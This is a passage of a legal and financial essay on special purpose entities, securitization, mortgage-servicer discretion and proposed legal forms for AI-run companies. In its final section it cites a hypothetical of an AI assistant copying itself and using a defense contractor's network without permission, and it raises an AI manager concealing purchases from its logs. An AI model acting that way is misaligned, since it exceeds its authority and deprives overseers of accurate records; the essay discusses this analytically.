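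Some evidence suggests that such checks work. First Brands executives told the examiner that European banks often drew invoice data directly from a company's systems, which would have exposed false invoices quickly. European teams at Citi and BBVA turned First Brands down after noticing problems with the information it gave them. In North America, some factoring firms charged First Brands rates of 20% to 30%, so they must have known it was a risky customer, but few seem to have asked to see an invoice.

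### People who never agreed to the limits

These lenders could at least have insisted on better checks, whereas a pedestrian hit by a car has no contract with its owner. The pedestrian can sue, but winning is not much use if the defendant owns nothing.

In *The Death of Liability* (1996), LoPucki argued that more and more businesses would arrange their assets so that court judgments couldn't be enforced against them. A court enforces a judgment by taking property, so a company can escape by making sure somebody else owns or has first claim on everything it uses. It can mortgage its assets heavily, keep them in sister companies, or sell them to an SPE through a securitization. LoPucki thought computers would speed this up because they made it cheap to keep separate books for many small companies.

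An owner can limit liability simply by splitting a business into several companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi injured a man, and the company that owned it had only two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. Carlton owned ten such companies. New York's highest court refused to make him pay personally just because he had split up his fleet. It said that if the minimum insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

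The law professor James White replied to LoPucki in *Corporate Judgment Proofing* (1998). He examined the accounts of public companies and found no sign that they were emptying themselves of assets as LoPucki had predicted. This is good evidence about large companies, which need credit and have reputations to protect, but weaker evidence about two-cab taxi firms, whose accounts are private and whose owners have much less to lose.

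Schwarcz made a different objection in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999). A company that sells its assets to outsiders at a fair price still has the cash, which an injured person can claim. To become judgment-proof, it would have to sell the assets for less than they are worth or give the cash away, and it would normally lose money either way. He accepted that moving assets to an affiliate is different, because the owner keeps them.

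The second half of that reply is a large concession, since Carlton's companies were all affiliates. LoPucki's prediction that liability would die has not come true, but anyone who can split a dangerous business into small companies can use the method he described. Compulsory insurance and minimum capital are the most direct answers, because they guarantee that there is some money to claim, no matter who owns the company.

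In *Bankruptcy-Remote Structuring*, Schwarcz weighs the public benefits of SPEs against their harms to society. He finds no direct harm to a sponsor's unsecured creditors, and notes that they rarely ask for contract terms forbidding securitization. That is reasonable evidence about banks and bondholders, but not about creditors who never negotiated a contract with the sponsor, such as pedestrians injured in an accident.

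He counts only indirect costs. A sponsor that keeps an SPE's profits but not its losses may take bigger risks with it. Lenders that plan to sell their loans may make worse ones. Complex deals can hide debts, and short-term funding can disappear. These all make a financial collapse more likely, and he cites an estimate that the 2008 crisis cost more than $22 trillion.

Schwarcz writes that if SPEs contribute 10% to the likelihood of another such collapse, their social cost might be $2.2 trillion, and if they contribute 50%, it might be $11 trillion. These figures are expected costs only if the percentages are percentage points added to the chance of a collapse. If SPEs instead raised that chance by a tenth, say from 5% to 5.5%, the expected cost would be $110 billion. Schwarcz offers the figures as rough limits, and they mainly show how little anyone knows about this cost.

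The benefits, which include cheaper borrowing, more lending and perhaps more jobs, are also hard to measure. Schwarcz therefore declines to say whether ordinary securitization does more good than harm. He thinks the benefits should clearly outweigh the costs before anyone relies on the comparison, because a financial collapse would hurt many people who had no part in the deals.

He is much more confident about ring-fenced utilities such as Portland General Electric. If an electricity company fails, its customers can't switch to another one, and the main cost of protecting it is legal fees. He also thinks project companies are more likely than ordinary securitizations to be worth their social costs. They build useful things such as toll roads, and their sponsors usually put in a meaningful amount of their own money.

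This judgment about project companies seems too favourable. Schwarcz focuses on the harm from a financial collapse, which a toll road is unlikely to cause. But unlike a trust that holds car loans, a toll road can flood a farm or pollute a river. His own footnotes cite scholars who argue that project SPEs shield sponsors from environmental and human rights risks, and that affected communities have little legal recourse because they aren't parties to the contracts. If he had counted those harms too, the project company might have looked worse than the securitization trust.

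### What a group of narrow companies can do

A purpose clause limits one company, and a sponsor can always form another. Schwarcz puts the cost of setting up a securitization SPE at $100,000 to $200,000, and a plain limited liability company costs far less. Dock Road's developer could get almost everything that the warehouse company's agreement forbids by giving each activity its own company:

| Company | Its only business | What it owns |
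|---|---|---|
| Dock Road LLC | Leasing out the warehouse | The $20 million warehouse, with a $13 million mortgage |
| Dock Plot LLC | Holding the land next door | The land, bought with a loan |
| Dock Solar LLC | Renting the warehouse roof and selling power | Solar panels, bought with a loan |
| Dock Haulage LLC | Delivering goods from the warehouse | $50,000 in cash; it rents its trucks |

Each company keeps to its purpose, and together they run a property, energy and haulage business. Dock Road's bank has no reason to object, because none of the new companies' creditors can claim the warehouse, which is the protection an SPE is meant to provide.

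Suppose one of the trucks injures a cyclist and a court awards her $3 million, but Dock Haulage has only $1 million of insurance. She can collect at most $1.05 million, even though the developer's stake in the warehouse is worth $7 million. If one company had owned everything, she could have claimed against that $7 million. Nobody has broken a covenant, but the limits that protect the bank also prevent her from collecting the rest of the award.

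Groups can also get around borrowing limits. Each lender to First Brands could cap the debt of the SPE it lent to, but that cap did not limit the other SPEs' debts or prevent them from pledging the same goods. National Law Review advises lenders to make the borrower report every financing programme in the group and to set limits that apply across all of them. Such limits bind the sponsor as well as the SPE, so they lose some of the simplicity that made the SPE attractive.

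Even companies with different sponsors can together create a risk that none of them creates alone. Schwarcz points out that one failing SPE would not threaten the financial system, but in 2007 many of them held the same kind of mortgages and got into trouble at the same time. They failed together partly because each had kept to its narrow business. Schwarcz suggests requiring SPEs to hold more varied assets, though he admits that nobody can always predict which assets will lose value at the same time.

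Courts can sometimes treat a group as one company, but usually only after it has failed. In First Brands, the examiner concluded that the company and its SPEs had worked as a single enterprise. 9fin reports that he found "colorable" claims for substantive consolidation, meaning they were plausible enough to pursue but not yet proven. Lenders to some of the SPEs wanted them kept separate and had asked the court to dismiss them from the bankruptcy, according to Bloomberg Government's *First Brands Lenders Allege ‘Widespread Fraud’ in Court Filing* (2025).

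Both positions are understandable. If First Brands' managers moved money and goods freely between the companies, it seems wrong for creditors' repayment to depend on which company owes them. But some of the SPEs' lenders may have lent against inventory that really existed, relying on First Brands' promise to keep the SPEs separate. Consolidation would make those lenders share what is left with everyone else First Brands deceived.

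## How much discretion can such an entity have, and what happens when circumstances change?

Entities with narrow purposes can still differ widely in how much they have to decide. One sentence is enough to describe the business of a trust that holds car loans, or of a company that delivers electricity to millions of Texans. But a spreadsheet could do most of the trust's work, while the electricity company needs engineers, repair crews and a board. The more an entity has to decide, the harder it is for drafters to write its limits in advance and for outsiders to notice a breach.

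### Five entities, from the fewest decisions to the most

| Entity | Who decides | Main written limits | How an outsider could spot a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool of car loans | A trustee applies formulas; a servicer deals with borrowers | No new business, a set order of payment | Recalculate the payments from the servicer's reports |
| Collateralized loan obligation (CLO) | An investment manager | Caps on each borrower, each industry and low-rated loans | Compare the monthly list of loans with the caps |
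| Single-property borrower | The owner, or a property manager it hires | One building, little other debt, lender's consent to large leases | Check property records, rent lists and accounts |
| Project company | Its managers and contractors | One project, limits on debt, asset sales and payouts to owners | Engineers' reports and lender-controlled accounts |
| Ring-fenced utility | A full board and its managers | Limits on dividends, debt and dealings with the parent | Regulatory filings and audits |

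A collateralized loan obligation (CLO) is an SPE that typically owns loans to 100 to 300 companies. Its manager can usually buy and sell loans for the first four or five years. Suppose a CLO holds $500 million of loans and may put no more than 2% into any one company. If the monthly report shows $12 million lent to one retailer, any reader can see that the loan exceeds the $10 million cap. But the report can't show whether the manager sold another loan too cheaply, or bought a poor one that met every test.

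CLOs have also had trouble when circumstances changed. When a company restructures its debts, lenders who put in new money often get better terms than those who don't. Many older CLO contracts kept the manager from doing this because the new loan or shares failed the tests for what the CLO could buy. These tests were meant to keep risky assets out, but they could leave the CLO worse off on a loan it already owned. From about 2020, new CLO contracts commonly gave managers limited room to buy assets in a restructuring.

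Dock Road, the warehouse company from earlier sections, has to choose tenants, set rents and decide when to replace the roof. One tenant might offer $1.3 million a year for two years and another $1.2 million a year for ten. Both leases fit the purpose clause, so the bank can only protect itself by asking to approve large leases.

A project company has more choices still. S&P Global Ratings' *Project Finance Transaction Structure Methodology* (2014) treats it as an operating business with a limited purpose. Like Dock Road's, its debt limit has to allow borrowing for day-to-day business, though not borrowing that benefits the shareholders. Essential assets must stay in the project, and an independent insurance expert judges whether the project has enough cover. The company pays its running costs and lenders before its owners, in a set order.

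Lenders to a project may also need the power to step in when something goes wrong. S&P looks for a remedy that is either automatic, such as replacing the operator, or controlled by someone qualified, such as an independent technical expert. It does not consider the trustee qualified. A trustee can follow a payment formula for car loans but lacks the expertise to judge whether a power plant needs a new turbine.

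### Autopilot

Accountants had to think about discretion to decide whose accounts an SPE belonged in. A company normally includes another company in its accounts if it controls that company, usually by holding most of the votes, but there is almost nothing to vote on in a car-loan trust.

SIC-12, an international accounting rule from 1998, described many SPEs as running on "autopilot", meaning that they operate in a predetermined way and nobody has explicit authority over their activities after they are set up. The International Accounting Standards Board's *Understanding the purpose and design of an investee* repeats this explanation. According to SIC-12, such an entity can still be controlled, because the party that fixed the rules for its own benefit often exercised control at the start, and the autopilot keeps that control in place.

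The car lender from the first section wrote its SPE's rules and gets whatever cash is left over, so under SIC-12 it might well have to include the SPE in its accounts even if it never gave the SPE another instruction.

The IASB's *Application of the Proposed Consolidations Framework* (2006), a staff paper, places entities on a continuum from an ordinary operating subsidiary to a securitization. A typical securitization has one activity, policies set in advance and too little equity to operate without other financial support. The staff thought a narrower purpose makes it easier to set policies in advance but doesn't guarantee this. Many entities combine fixed policies with real business decisions, and the staff saw no clear boundary between the two types.

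This is a better description than a simple division between SPEs and businesses. For example, a research company with a single project has a narrow purpose, but nobody can write down in advance what it should do after a failed experiment.

### Where the decisions go

Even an entity on autopilot usually has someone making decisions for it. If a car owner loses her job, the servicer decides whether to repossess the car or give her two more months, because the trust that owns her loan can't. The servicer's contract typically requires it to follow accepted industry practice. Its choice affects the investors' money and may also affect what they know, since an extension can make a late loan look current. That may delay a trigger that would have redirected cash to the senior noteholders.

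The IASB staff distinguished control from management. A manager has only a delegated right to make day-to-day decisions about the assets, while the benefits may go to somebody else. This distinction helps accountants decide where to report the assets, but it does little to protect investors from a manager who makes bad decisions. For that, investors have to rely on the manager's contract and pay, and on the threat of replacement.

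Servicing a loan that is up to date is fairly easy to specify (Kruger, 2016, *The Effect of Mortgage Securitization on Foreclosure and Modification*). Delinquent loans involve far more judgment. A mortgage servicer can write to, telephone or visit the borrower, accept partial payments, agree to a repayment plan, change the loan, or let the owner sell the house for less than the debt. Each option might suit one borrower and waste money on another.

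The purpose clause restricts the trust, but a separate firm makes most of the important choices. An outsider who checks only whether the trust has kept to its purpose will miss those choices.

### Oncor: a large business kept separate

A utility can't hand off its decisions as easily as a typical special purpose entity can. Regulators often ring-fence it from its parent instead, as Oregon's regulators did with Portland General Electric. Schwarcz explains that American utilities usually belong to holding companies, which may invest in riskier businesses that regulators don't oversee. Ring-fencing is meant to protect the utility from those risks and to stop the parent from draining the utility's money.

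Oncor runs the largest electricity distribution network in Texas. In 2007 private-equity investors bought its parent, TXU, for about $45 billion, mostly with borrowed money, and renamed it Energy Future Holdings. The group also owned power plants whose profits depended heavily on the price of natural gas. Gas prices later fell, and in April 2014 Energy Future Holdings filed for bankruptcy with more than $40 billion of debt.

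Oncor stayed out of its parent's bankruptcy and kept delivering electricity. It had its own debts and accounts, a majority of independent directors, and limits on the dividends it could pay its parent. Outside investors had also bought almost 20% of the company in 2008, so the parent could not treat it as wholly its own. Similarly, S&P's project-finance criteria typically don't call for independent directors where other owners can block a bankruptcy filing.

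The ring-fence mainly restricted who could take Oncor's money, make it responsible for other companies' debts or put it into bankruptcy. It did not cover operating decisions, such as which power lines to replace or how many crews to send out after a storm. Texas regulators oversaw Oncor's prices and service separately. Oncor could therefore use a great deal of judgment in running its power network but had little freedom to rescue its parent.

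Still, the separation wasn't complete, because Oncor's largest customer was a retail electricity supplier owned by the same group, so trouble at the parent could reduce Oncor's income. Oncor also had a regulated monopoly and steady revenue, and its parent's creditors had good reason to keep it financially sound, because they expected to be repaid partly from the sale of the parent's stake in it.

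The ring-fence also constrained buyers. In 2017 Texas regulators rejected a bid from the energy company NextEra, partly because it wanted more power over Oncor's board and dividends. Sempra, a California energy company, accepted continued limits and bought the parent's roughly 80% stake for $9.45 billion in March 2018.

Like Portland General, Oncor had a regulator that wanted the separation to last and could enforce it. A ring-fence that relied only on the parent's promises would be much weaker.

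### A rule that rewarded having nothing to decide

US accounting rules gave sponsors a strong reason to remove discretion from their SPEs. Under FAS 140, the American standard for transfers of financial assets, an SPE could be "qualifying" if it held only passive financial assets and its documents specified almost everything it was allowed to do. The sponsor of a qualifying SPE could usually leave the SPE's assets and debts off its own balance sheet, even when it kept much of the risk. The IASB staff paper calls such an entity "brain dead" because it needs only an administrator who works within set parameters.

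A company could gain a lot by avoiding this reporting. In its 2003 annual report, quoted in the same paper, Citigroup said it might restructure some of its other SPEs to keep them off its balance sheet. Including the entities at issue would have added $43 billion to its reported assets and liabilities. Citigroup's 2005 report described its credit-card and mortgage securitizations as qualifying SPEs, which were exempt from the test that could have put those other SPEs on its balance sheet.

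The weakness of the rule became obvious when house prices fell. Many subprime borrowers had loans with a low interest rate for two or three years and a much higher one afterwards. They had expected to refinance before the rate rose, but couldn't once their homes lost value. Freezing the rate might have kept many of them paying. But if a servicer changed thousands of loans that weren't yet in default, it was hard to argue that the documents had settled its decisions in advance.

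Some accountants worried that such changes would make the SPEs lose their qualifying status, according to IAS Plus (2007), Deloitte's accounting news service. The sponsor would then have to put the mortgages back on its own balance sheet, making it look more indebted at an especially bad time. *Why Don't Lenders Renegotiate More Home Mortgages?* (Adelino, Gerardi and Willen, 2010) reports that under earlier SEC rules, even contacting a borrower less than 60 days behind could jeopardize the loan's off-balance-sheet treatment.

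### How the regulators relaxed it

In June 2007, members of Congress asked the SEC whether servicers could change a loan once default was "reasonably foreseeable", or only after the borrower had missed payments. The question appears in a staff memorandum sent with a letter from the SEC's chairman, Cox (2007). The magazine CFO reported that FAS 140 did not explicitly treat the two situations as the same, but Cox replied that the changes allowed after a default should also be acceptable when default was reasonably foreseeable.

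That answer still seemed to require someone to judge each borrower's prospects. The American Securitization Forum, an industry group, worked with the US Treasury on a faster method that sorted borrowers into groups. Servicers could freeze the rate, generally for five years, for borrowers who were keeping up with their payments but seemed unable to refinance or afford the higher rate. About 1.8 million subprime borrowers faced rate increases over the next two years, and the forum wanted servicers to work out nearly two-thirds of these loans, according to Compliance Week.

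On January 8, 2008, the SEC's chief accountant, Conrad Hewitt, wrote that his office "will not object" if sponsors kept these loans off their balance sheets after such changes. This gave the industry an exception for only one group of loans and one plan, and Hewitt warned readers not to extend his office's view to other cases by analogy (SEC, 2008).

Critics thought Hewitt was bending the rule. CFO wrote that the guidance seemed to strain the accounting principle. Accountancy Age's *Hewitt rattles investors by backing plans to hide debt* reports that a member of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, said the industry had already received exemptions from FAS 140 and that he had no sympathy for another.

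Both sides had a point. Refusing to relax the rule could have forced families out of their homes to preserve an accounting category. But sponsors had received favourable treatment because their SPEs supposedly had almost nothing to decide. They now wanted to keep that treatment while servicers made some of the most important decisions in the trusts' history.

Hewitt's letter also asked for the rule itself to be reconsidered, and the Center for Audit Quality (2008), an American audit body, listed this as one of the letter's three topics. In September 2008, two SEC officials told the Senate that market developments had shown that FASB needed to act quickly (White and Kroeker, 2008). In 2009 FASB abolished the qualifying category, effective from 2010.

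Under the replacement rules, accountants ask who has the power to direct the activities that most affect an entity's results, and whether that party is also exposed to significant losses or gains. FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) recognizes that many of these entities have no governing board. For a mortgage trust, the most important power may be deciding what to do with loans in default, even though no one uses that power while all the borrowers are paying. This test is more realistic than asking whether the documents make the entity look passive.

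### Did securitization block changes to mortgages?

Besides accounting, servicers' incentives were a possible obstacle. A bank that keeps a mortgage bears the loss if it forecloses unwisely, but when a servicer for a securitization trust does so, investors bear most of the loss. Economists compared delinquent mortgages that banks had kept with similar ones in trusts, but disagreed sharply about the results.

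Piskorski, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Securitization and distressed loan renegotiation*, found that foreclosure rates on delinquent loans were 3 to 7 percentage points lower (13% to 32% in relative terms) when a bank held the loan than when it was securitized. The comparison could mislead if the securitized loans were worse in ways the data didn't record, so they also used contracts that made some lenders buy back loans that went bad soon after securitization. The loans that returned to lenders had lower foreclosure rates than those that stayed in the trusts.

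Adelino and colleagues objected that a lower foreclosure rate doesn't prove that a bank modified more loans. They looked for modifications directly in a dataset covering about 60% of the US mortgage market. The dataset didn't label modified loans, so they searched for unexpected changes in interest rates, balances and repayment periods. They followed loans made from 2005 onwards until September 2008, just before the government intervened heavily in the financial system.

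They found no meaningful difference in how often banks and trusts modified seriously delinquent loans. Fewer than 2% of the borrowers got lower payments within a year, and only 8.6% got any change at all. Before adjusting for the type of loan, the gaps between banks and trusts were 0.8 and 0.1 percentage points. About 55% of the loans became current again within a year without any modification.

That last figure may explain why even a bank that owned the whole loan might refuse to help. Suppose 100 borrowers fall behind, and 55 would recover without help. A $20,000 concession to each would save another 20 from foreclosure, while 25 would default anyway. If each foreclosure costs the lender $60,000, the concessions save it $1.2 million. But the lender gives up $1.5 million to the 75 borrowers who keep paying, so it does better to offer nothing.

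*The Role of Securitization in Mortgage Renegotiation* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2011) used better data. Large banks had reported to regulators what they did with each troubled loan, so the researchers didn't have to guess which loans had changed. They compared loans that got into trouble in 2008 and were handled by the same servicer. Within six months, lenders renegotiated bank-held loans 4.2 to 5.7 percentage points more often than securitized loans, a relative difference of 26% to 36%. Borrowers with modified bank-held loans also defaulted again less often, by 3.5 percentage points.

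This result is harder to dismiss because the comparison is between loans handled by the same servicer, so it can't be explained by trusts hiring worse servicers. But the loans that banks kept might still have been different in kind from the ones they sold.

Kruger dealt with that problem by using the sudden freeze in the market for private mortgage securities in August 2007, which left banks with many large mortgages they had planned to sell. The loans made just before the freeze were similar to those made earlier in the year but much more likely to stay with a bank. He also compared them with smaller mortgages, which the government-sponsored firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could still buy, to account for other changes in lending over those months.

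He found that securitization raised the chance of a completed foreclosure within a year of serious delinquency by 7.5 percentage points. It reduced the chance of a modification by 5 to 11 points, depending on how he measured modifications. One of his measures used essentially the same method as Adelino and colleagues. He also found an effect when he counted only modifications made by September 2008, their cut-off date. So neither their method of identifying modifications nor their cut-off date can easily explain why they found no difference.

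Kruger estimated that securitization caused about 950,000 of 5.3 million American foreclosures. He assumed that half of the 5.3 million involved privately securitized loans, and that 36% of those foreclosures would not have happened if banks had kept the loans. He called the estimate rough because it applies results from large mortgages made in 2007 to a much wider range of loans.

The evidence that the trusts made loan changes rarer now seems stronger than the evidence against it, mainly because of Agarwal and colleagues' direct data and Kruger's study design. But lenders were reluctant to change loans even without trusts. Adelino and colleagues were right that banks rarely changed their own loans early in the crisis, and Ghent found only a handful of concessionary changes in a sample of home loans from the Great Depression, long before modern securitization.

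### Permission to help, but no pay for it

Some of the trusts' documents limited the number or type of loan modifications, but the legal scholar John Hunt concluded, in a review that Adelino and colleagues cite, that in most cases servicers could run large modification programmes without breaking the plain terms. Investors in subprime mortgages had filed more than 800 lawsuits by the end of 2008, and none was about a servicer's right to modify a loan.

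Kruger collected servicing contracts and also found that servicers usually had broad discretion. Loans whose contracts restricted modifications ended in foreclosure more often, but such restrictions were too rare and loose to explain the whole gap between trusts and banks.

He put more weight on how servicers were paid. They could either foreclose or work out an affordable payment, but the contracts reimbursed them only for the costs of foreclosure and gave them no explicit reward for avoiding one. A servicer that spent $1,000 in staff time working out an affordable payment bore that cost itself, while most of the benefit went to the investors.

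Investors might have wanted to change the contracts once they saw this. But a passive trust couldn't renegotiate for them, the amendment rules were strict, and the investors were scattered. *Multiple Tranches Information Asymmetry and the Impediments to Mortgage Renegotiation* (2019) found that servicers were more likely to renegotiate loans in pools with fewer classes of notes, which is consistent with divided ownership making renegotiation harder.

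The government tried to fix the incentives in 2009 with the Home Affordable Modification Program. It paid servicers $1,000 for each loan they modified, and more if the borrower kept up with payments. It also set a standard test for whether modifying a loan would be better for the lender than foreclosing. It did not override specific limits in the contracts, but servicers that followed its test had some legal protection.

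Kruger found that the programme narrowed the difference in completed foreclosures between securitized and bank-held loans, but a gap of 5.9 percentage points remained for eligible loans that became delinquent in 2010. Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues found in *Policy Intervention in Debt Renegotiation* that the programme reached only a third of the borrowers it was meant for, largely because a few big servicers renegotiated little. Those servicers had permission, a written test and a fee for each success, but they also needed the staff and systems to deal with borrowers one at a time.

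## What legal form might an AI-run company take, and would its purpose be limited?

A mortgage trust has no staff, so it hires a servicer to make its hard decisions. If the law let software run a company, an AI agent could make such decisions inside the company. Legal scholars have argued for about ten years over whether American law already allows this. More recently, three academics and a Delaware committee have proposed new legal forms for AI-run companies. Both proposals are mainly meant to make such a company easy to identify and sue. The Delaware proposal would also require the company to state what business it is in, but its owner could change the statement at any time.

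### A company with no people in it

Software is not a legal person, so it can't itself own property or make contracts. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) argued that software could get much the same powers through an LLC. Courts enforce an LLC's operating agreement, and that agreement can make the company's actions depend on almost anything, including a program's output.

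Suppose a programmer forms an LLC whose agreement commits it to place every order that her purchasing program produces. If the program produces an order for 200 bicycle tires, the company has decided to buy them. She then gives the program to the LLC and resigns as its only member. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* describes the result as a permanently memberless LLC that owns the system running it. Bayern thought such a company was possible in certain US states. It would be harder to create in a state where an LLC dissolves once it has no members.

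Some critics replied that courts would find a way to stop this. They thought Bayern's reading of the statutes went too far beyond legal experience, that judges would fear a robot takeover, or that the law exists to promote human rights. Bayern rejected these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). But his argument rests on the wording of statutes, which a judge might be less willing to follow if an ownerless company had injured someone.

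The technique does not limit the company's purpose. The programmer could write a narrow purpose into the agreement, but once she left, no member would remain to rewrite or enforce it.

LoPucki, who had predicted the death of liability in 1996, later called for bans on companies run by algorithms. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), he argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies would be useful mostly for crime. He also worried that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least.

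John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, instead proposes giving a legal form to software that runs a company, so that people the software harms have somebody to sue. He co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science*, "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", which asked what the law should do once software began to make contracts and pay suppliers. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) summarizes the essay as arguing that several states have no law that clearly stops an AI agent from running a company by itself.

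His co-author Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, had been more doubtful about existing law. According to Government Technology, she told the state's AI Commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC, because Delaware's rules require various "human touches". Her view is compatible with Bayern's technique, in which a person forms the company before the software takes over.

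### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues start with the problem of identifying which AI agent did something. In their example, a man lets an AI assistant fix his slow home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

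The law needs to know which person is behind an AI agent, which the paper calls "thin identity". The paper argues that the law also needs to know which collection of programs acts as a single agent with stable goals, or "thick identity", so that a penalty can change the behavior of the agent responsible. Punishing the owner may achieve little if no owner could have foreseen or prevented the harm.

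One proposed form is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AI agents would run and humans would own. The owners would have to disclose their ownership. A Delaware corporation can't work this way because its directors must be human. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, although courts could still hold them liable for fraud, for leaving the company with too little capital, or for their own wrongdoing.

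An AI manager holds the A-corp's digital key, which lets it act for the company. The manager can give other agents narrower permissions, called tokens. For example, one copy of the assistant might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the token before it deals with the agent, and every token can be traced to the A-corp and its owners.

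This seems a good solution to thin identity, and it uses security methods that banks and websites already rely on. The argument about thick identity is more speculative. It rests on the prediction that, because AI agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, a manager will share control only with agents whose goals match its own. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like single agents that respond to fines. But fines are a weak deterrent for an A-corp with few assets or an agent whose task is about to end.

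The A-corp isn't built around a stated purpose, and its first AI manager can take any action the law permits. The proposal leaves the full list of an A-corp's powers to policymakers, but suggests that a public registry could record what each agent may do. For example, an agent might be allowed to deal in one class of asset, up to $10,000 at a time, until a certain date. A deal outside those limits would fail to verify, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.

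Such permissions have an advantage over a purpose clause because they can stop a deal before it happens. They work best for limits that software can check, such as a price or a date. A token that permits whatever is incidental to running a warehouse is much harder to write. Permissions also restrict junior agents more than the manager, which can issue new tokens. To keep the whole company to one business, somebody would have to limit the manager's own key, which the proposal leaves optional.

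An A-corp also couldn't escape a contract by arguing that one of its agents had acted *ultra vires*, because whatever an agent does under the A-corp's identity counts as the A-corp's act. This protects suppliers, but straying from the intended business then has no legal consequence of its own.

Argentina may also let AI agents run companies without human managers. Its government proposed a new legal form for this, the "Automated Company", in a bill it submitted to the legislature on May 29, 2026. These companies would have to state in their charters that they are automated and include "Automatizada" in their names. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, an article by the three A-corp scholars on CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that this would label the companies without restraining them. The bill would make a company pay for harm its agents cause, but without keys, a registry or disclosure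 of owners, a victim might never find the right company. The historian Yuval Noah Harari opposes any legal personhood for AI because he fears it would give AI wide access to financial and political systems. The scholars reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least make them visible.

### Delaware's draft

Delaware's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a House of Representatives draft dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent and owned by a single member. The proposal came from a state resolution that, according to Delaware News, asked the AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026.

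AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt companies from particular rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would decide who could take part. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox could last up to 30 months. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

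An AIC in the sandbox could do business only with other entities, so it could supply a restaurant company but not sell dinner to individuals. It would have to tell each counterparty that the test was temporary, that Delaware didn't endorse it, and how to complain.

Suppose a software firm forms Coldparts AIC to buy spare parts for commercial refrigerators and resell them to restaurant companies. Its certificate of formation, which anyone can read, must include a statement of purpose, defined in the draft as a "reasonably detailed description of the nature, purpose, and scope of the business". Coldparts has the power to do what is necessary or convenient for its activities within that statement. The software firm can't loosen the limit privately, because the operating agreement may not vary the statement.

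Delaware requires much less of an ordinary corporation, which may state its purpose as any lawful act or activity. An AIC may also have any lawful purpose except banking, but the draft doesn't explain how much detail is reasonable when stating it. The Secretary of State can reject filings that break the rules, and would probably reject a statement that read "any lawful business". A list of forty trades might pass. Nineteenth-century lawyers used lists like that to get around the *ultra vires* rule.

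The member may also amend the statement at any time. If Coldparts' agent found a way to make money from coffee machines, the software firm could file an amendment to add them without the consent of any creditor or customer.

The sandbox approval is harder to change. An applicant must apply separately for each "innovation" it wants to test, and the committee can attach conditions. The sandbox's administrator, who is the Secretary of State or a person she chooses, can suspend a company for activity outside its approved application. So the administrator might still suspend Coldparts over coffee machines, even after Coldparts amends its certificate.

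Outsiders can't check that limit, however. Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the draft exempts many records submitted to regulators from the state's freedom of information law. The application is one of them, so a supplier couldn't look it up. The supplier could look up the statement of purpose, but the member can rewrite that document alone, which isn't true of the application.

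The draft also doesn't connect the company's purpose to the agent's instructions. The operating agreement must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training, but needn't mention what the member has told it to do. The software firm could tell its agent only to make as much money as possible, even if the certificate confined Coldparts to refrigerator parts. The agent would have a duty to obey the law on AICs, but nobody would have to include the company's purpose in its goals.

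### Who could act if the company strayed

Several people could respond if Coldparts started buying coffee machines without amending its statement:

| Who can act | What they would need to show | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox administrator | Reasonable grounds to believe the company is acting, or about to act, outside its purpose or approved application | Immediate suspension or an order to dissolve the company |
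| A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General | In the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, that the company is acting outside its purpose | Dissolution or another remedy |
| Someone with a claim against the company | That the member caused or allowed the business, and knew or should have known it was outside the purpose | The member's personal liability |

These remedies are stronger than those for an ordinary corporation. A creditor could go to court because the company had left its stated business, even if it was still paying its bills. The administrator could act faster. The member could appeal to the sandbox committee but not to a court.

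Someone would first have to notice that the company had acted outside its purpose. The AI manager must document every action in a signed record, the member must keep the records for at least two years after the test, and the administrator can demand to see them, but nobody is required to read them. According to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee behind the proposal, described logs that an attorney reviews. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes limits encoded in the agent and a check before each action. Both ideas would make the purpose easier to enforce, but the June draft contains neither.

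Fasken also questions how far anyone could trust the records if the agent that keeps them could influence them. With an accurate log, the administrator could easily find the coffee machines, but would have to rely on bank statements and complaints if the agent concealed its purchases.

### Would an out-of-purpose contract bind the company?

Suppose Coldparts' agent agrees to buy 500 coffee machines for $150,000. Their market value falls to $90,000 before delivery, and the software firm wants to cancel. The firm argues that Coldparts never had the power to buy coffee machines.

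The draft gives this argument some support. Coldparts' powers extend only to activities within its statement of purpose. The law would also treat the seller as knowing everything in the company's filings, so the seller would struggle to claim that it thought the agent had authority. Under Delaware's corporation statute, a corporation's act isn't invalid just because the corporation lacked the power to do it. The AIC draft has no equivalent rule, though it does expressly protect a company's contracts when the company hasn't paid its annual tax. The software firm could argue that the drafters knew how to protect contracts and chose not to protect those that exceed a company's powers.

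The seller also has good arguments. The draft makes the AI manager an agent of the company and has no provision voiding acts outside the company's purpose. It provides for suspension, dissolution and the member's liability, which suggests that these are the intended consequences of such acts. General principles of law and equity fill any gaps, and a court might use them to make Coldparts pay for machines it had already accepted.

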